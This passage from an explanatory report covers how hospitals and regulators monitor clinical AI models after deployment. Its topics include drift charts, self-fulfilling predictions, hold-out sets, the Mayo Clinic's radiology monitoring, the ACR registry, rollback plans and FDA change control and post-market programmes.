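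Feng and colleagues applied their version of the CUSUM chart to past records from a calculator that estimates the risk of nausea after surgery. The chart raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when the model was fixed, but a model they kept retraining stayed well calibrated.

### When a prediction makes itself true

The opposite error is more dangerous because the model appears to perform well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only the patients predicted to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds radiotherapy from the patients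 it would help most.

With invented survival rates for 100 patients of each kind, and no benefit from radiation for slow-growing tumours, the result looks like this:

| Policy | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70 | 40 | 0.65 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 70 | 20 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUC improves, so a dashboard that tracked only AUC would show a success. Calibration hints at the harm, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them survived. But someone who saw that gap might conclude that the model was too optimistic and lower its prediction to 20%, which would make the harmful policy look even better justified.

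van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simplified setting, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for deciding on treatment. Stable accuracy is thus a poor goal for any model that is supposed to change what doctors do. A hospital has to compare how patients fare with and without the model, and know whom it treated before.

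### Hold-out sets and their ethical limits

A hold-out set is a group of patients whose doctors do not see the model's score. Their outcomes reflect ordinary care, so a developer can retrain the model on data that its scores have not influenced. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, analyse how large the group should be. A larger group gives a better update but deprives more people of the score. They prove that, with a well-chosen size, the total cost for a population of N people can grow in proportion to N^(2/3), so a population 1,000 times as large would have only 100 times the total cost, or a tenth as much per person.

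Chislett and colleagues defend hold-out sets because everyone's scores may become less accurate without them. They compare three ways of choosing the group. Choosing patients at random gives the best data, but denies some patients a useful score without their consent. Choosing whole hospitals lets each doctor treat all patients alike, but makes care depend on where patients live. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients. The researchers also accept that even consent may not justify the risk of direct harm.

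Their defence works best for slow risks. A patient who misses a QRISK3 score this year can get one next year, and a doctor will still measure her blood pressure. It is much weaker for tools that detect emergencies such as sepsis. The death of the Kenyan patient whose red warnings stayed hidden illustrates this. For such tools, the methods of Feng and colleagues are a better choice despite their assumptions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists another alternative, giving a new model the old model's prediction as one of its inputs so that the new model can learn how people respond to that prediction. This also works only if researchers can use the data to separate that response from other causes.

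### The Mayo Clinic's programme

The Mayo Clinic's radiology team runs 17 algorithms it developed, more than 10,000 times a week in total. Before the team began systematic monitoring in 2024, radiologists often had to report missing results. The team now gets automatic alerts about technical failures, checks usage and drift every week, and reviews each algorithm once a year.

The weekly number of runs dropped to zero for two algorithms. One, which traces nerve fibres in brain scans, had stopped receiving images because someone had changed the description attached to them. The team ran it on request until they had corrected the routing rules. The other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, had stopped receiving images after a change in the hospital's systems. The team formally withdrew it because another model could do the same job.

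A third algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, failed increasingly often during 2024. Individual reports showed no pattern, but the annual review traced the failures to large images with thin slices, many of them from a new type of CT scanner. The software could run for more than an hour on such an image before failing, whereas specialists needed a median of 44 minutes to outline the arteries by hand, or 19 minutes with the algorithm's draft. The team stopped sending the algorithm images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and began work on a new model.

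These cases are good evidence that counting runs is worthwhile, since an algorithm that receives no images produces no errors to notice. They are weaker evidence that counting helps detect wrong answers, because in all three cases the algorithm had produced no output. To find misleading output, the team still relies largely on staff reports, although for three algorithms it can also compare the output with the outlines that specialists corrected.

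### A national registry

Assess-AI, a registry that the American College of Radiology (ACR) launched in November 2024, pools data across hospitals. It records the scanner, imaging protocol and software version, and compares the AI's results with the radiologist's report. Each hospital can see how often the two disagree, compared with national figures and similar hospitals. The registry covers findings such as bleeding in the skull and blood clots in the lungs. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully live and dozens more were at some stage of joining.

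Radiologists' reports are a convenient but imperfect standard for checking an AI's output. Suppose an AI misses 10 of 100 bleeds, and radiologists who don't see its output catch all 10. The registry records 10 disagreements. If radiologists later rely on the AI and overlook 6 of those 10 bleeds, the registry records only 4 disagreements, and the hospital seems to have improved. Having radiologists read a small sample of scans without AI would expose this problem.

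Many hospitals do not continuously monitor the AI they deploy. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, most of them without continuous drift detection. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, an informatics chief at a large academic hospital said it once monitored nothing, then started with annual checks.

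### What has to follow an alarm

An alarm, like an audit, needs someone with the authority to act on it. Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, a US nonprofit that works on patient safety, urged hospitals to settle this before they buy, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). Someone has to be able to override the tool at once, someone has to decide whether a whole unit should stop using it, and someone has to declare it safe to switch back on. A breast-screening clinic's plan might look like this:

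| What to settle | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner | The lead radiologist, or a named deputy, can suspend the model the same day |
| Trigger for an investigation | A CUSUM chart passes its limit |
| Trigger for an immediate stop | A reference mammogram gets a different score, or the model gives an obvious tumour its lowest score |
| Fallback | Two radiologists read every image |
| Cases to recheck | All images since the last good reference run |
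| Restoration | The last sound version returns after it passes the reference cases |

The fallback is likely to be the hardest part. If most images now get one reading, returning to two readings nearly doubles the radiologists' work, and a clinic that has cut its staff cannot manage that on the day of the alarm. Switching a tool off can also remove a safeguard. If software moves urgent X-rays to the front of the queue, those patients will wait their ordinary turn when it is off. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* therefore advises hospitals to verify the fallback before they release the tool.

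Rechecking takes more work the longer a fault goes unnoticed. At 400 images a week, a fault caught by a weekly reference run leaves at most 400 images to reread, while one that a CUSUM chart detects after eight weeks leaves 3,200.

Rollback, which restores an earlier version of the model, helps only if an update caused the fault. If a new scanner caused it, the old version will receive the same unfamiliar images, so the clinic should keep those images away from the model, as the Mayo team did. *High Time for Pathology AI* likewise treats retraining as an option to consider after someone has found the cause of a shift, not as an automatic response. Rehearsing a rollback is also worthwhile, because the old version may no longer work with the hospital's current systems.

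### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, a significant change to an authorised medical device, including a repair, normally requires a new application to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get approval for specified changes in advance. The plan describes each change, how the maker will implement and test it, and what risks it could bring. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release any update that follows it without applying again.

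For example, the maker of a mammography model might plan to retrain it for new scanners, and promise to release an update only if it finds at least 80% of 200 cancers in images from the new scanner. An update that found 160 could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 74% to 85%, so the plan would need more cancers or a higher pass mark to rule out a loss of several percentage points. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for heart-imaging AI, recommends repeating every test from before the first deployment whenever the maker changes the model. An update outside the plan, such as one that let the software clear women without a radiologist, would still need a new application.

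These plans speed up repairs but don't find faults. A manufacturer may never learn that a hospital has changed its imaging protocol, and the hospital may not know that the model is sensitive to such changes.

### The FDA's work on real-world performance

The FDA is still working out how to monitor devices in use. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency asked hospitals and companies how they detect drift, what triggers a closer look and how they respond. It stated that the request was not guidance and proposed no change of policy. In August 2026, the agency issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The paper also covers monitoring and has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the agency aims, by the autumn of 2027, to finalise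 its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life.

The most concrete step is a contract for ECRI to monitor how AI devices perform in practice, announced on 3 December (ECRI, 2026). Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that a group of US hospitals will supply more than 12 months of data for public dashboards and independent reports. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027, so full results may not appear before 2028. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports of errors involving AI. Such reports can reveal a dramatic failure within days, but a rise in missed cancers from 5% to 8% would produce few of them, because each missed cancer looks like those radiologists have always missed.
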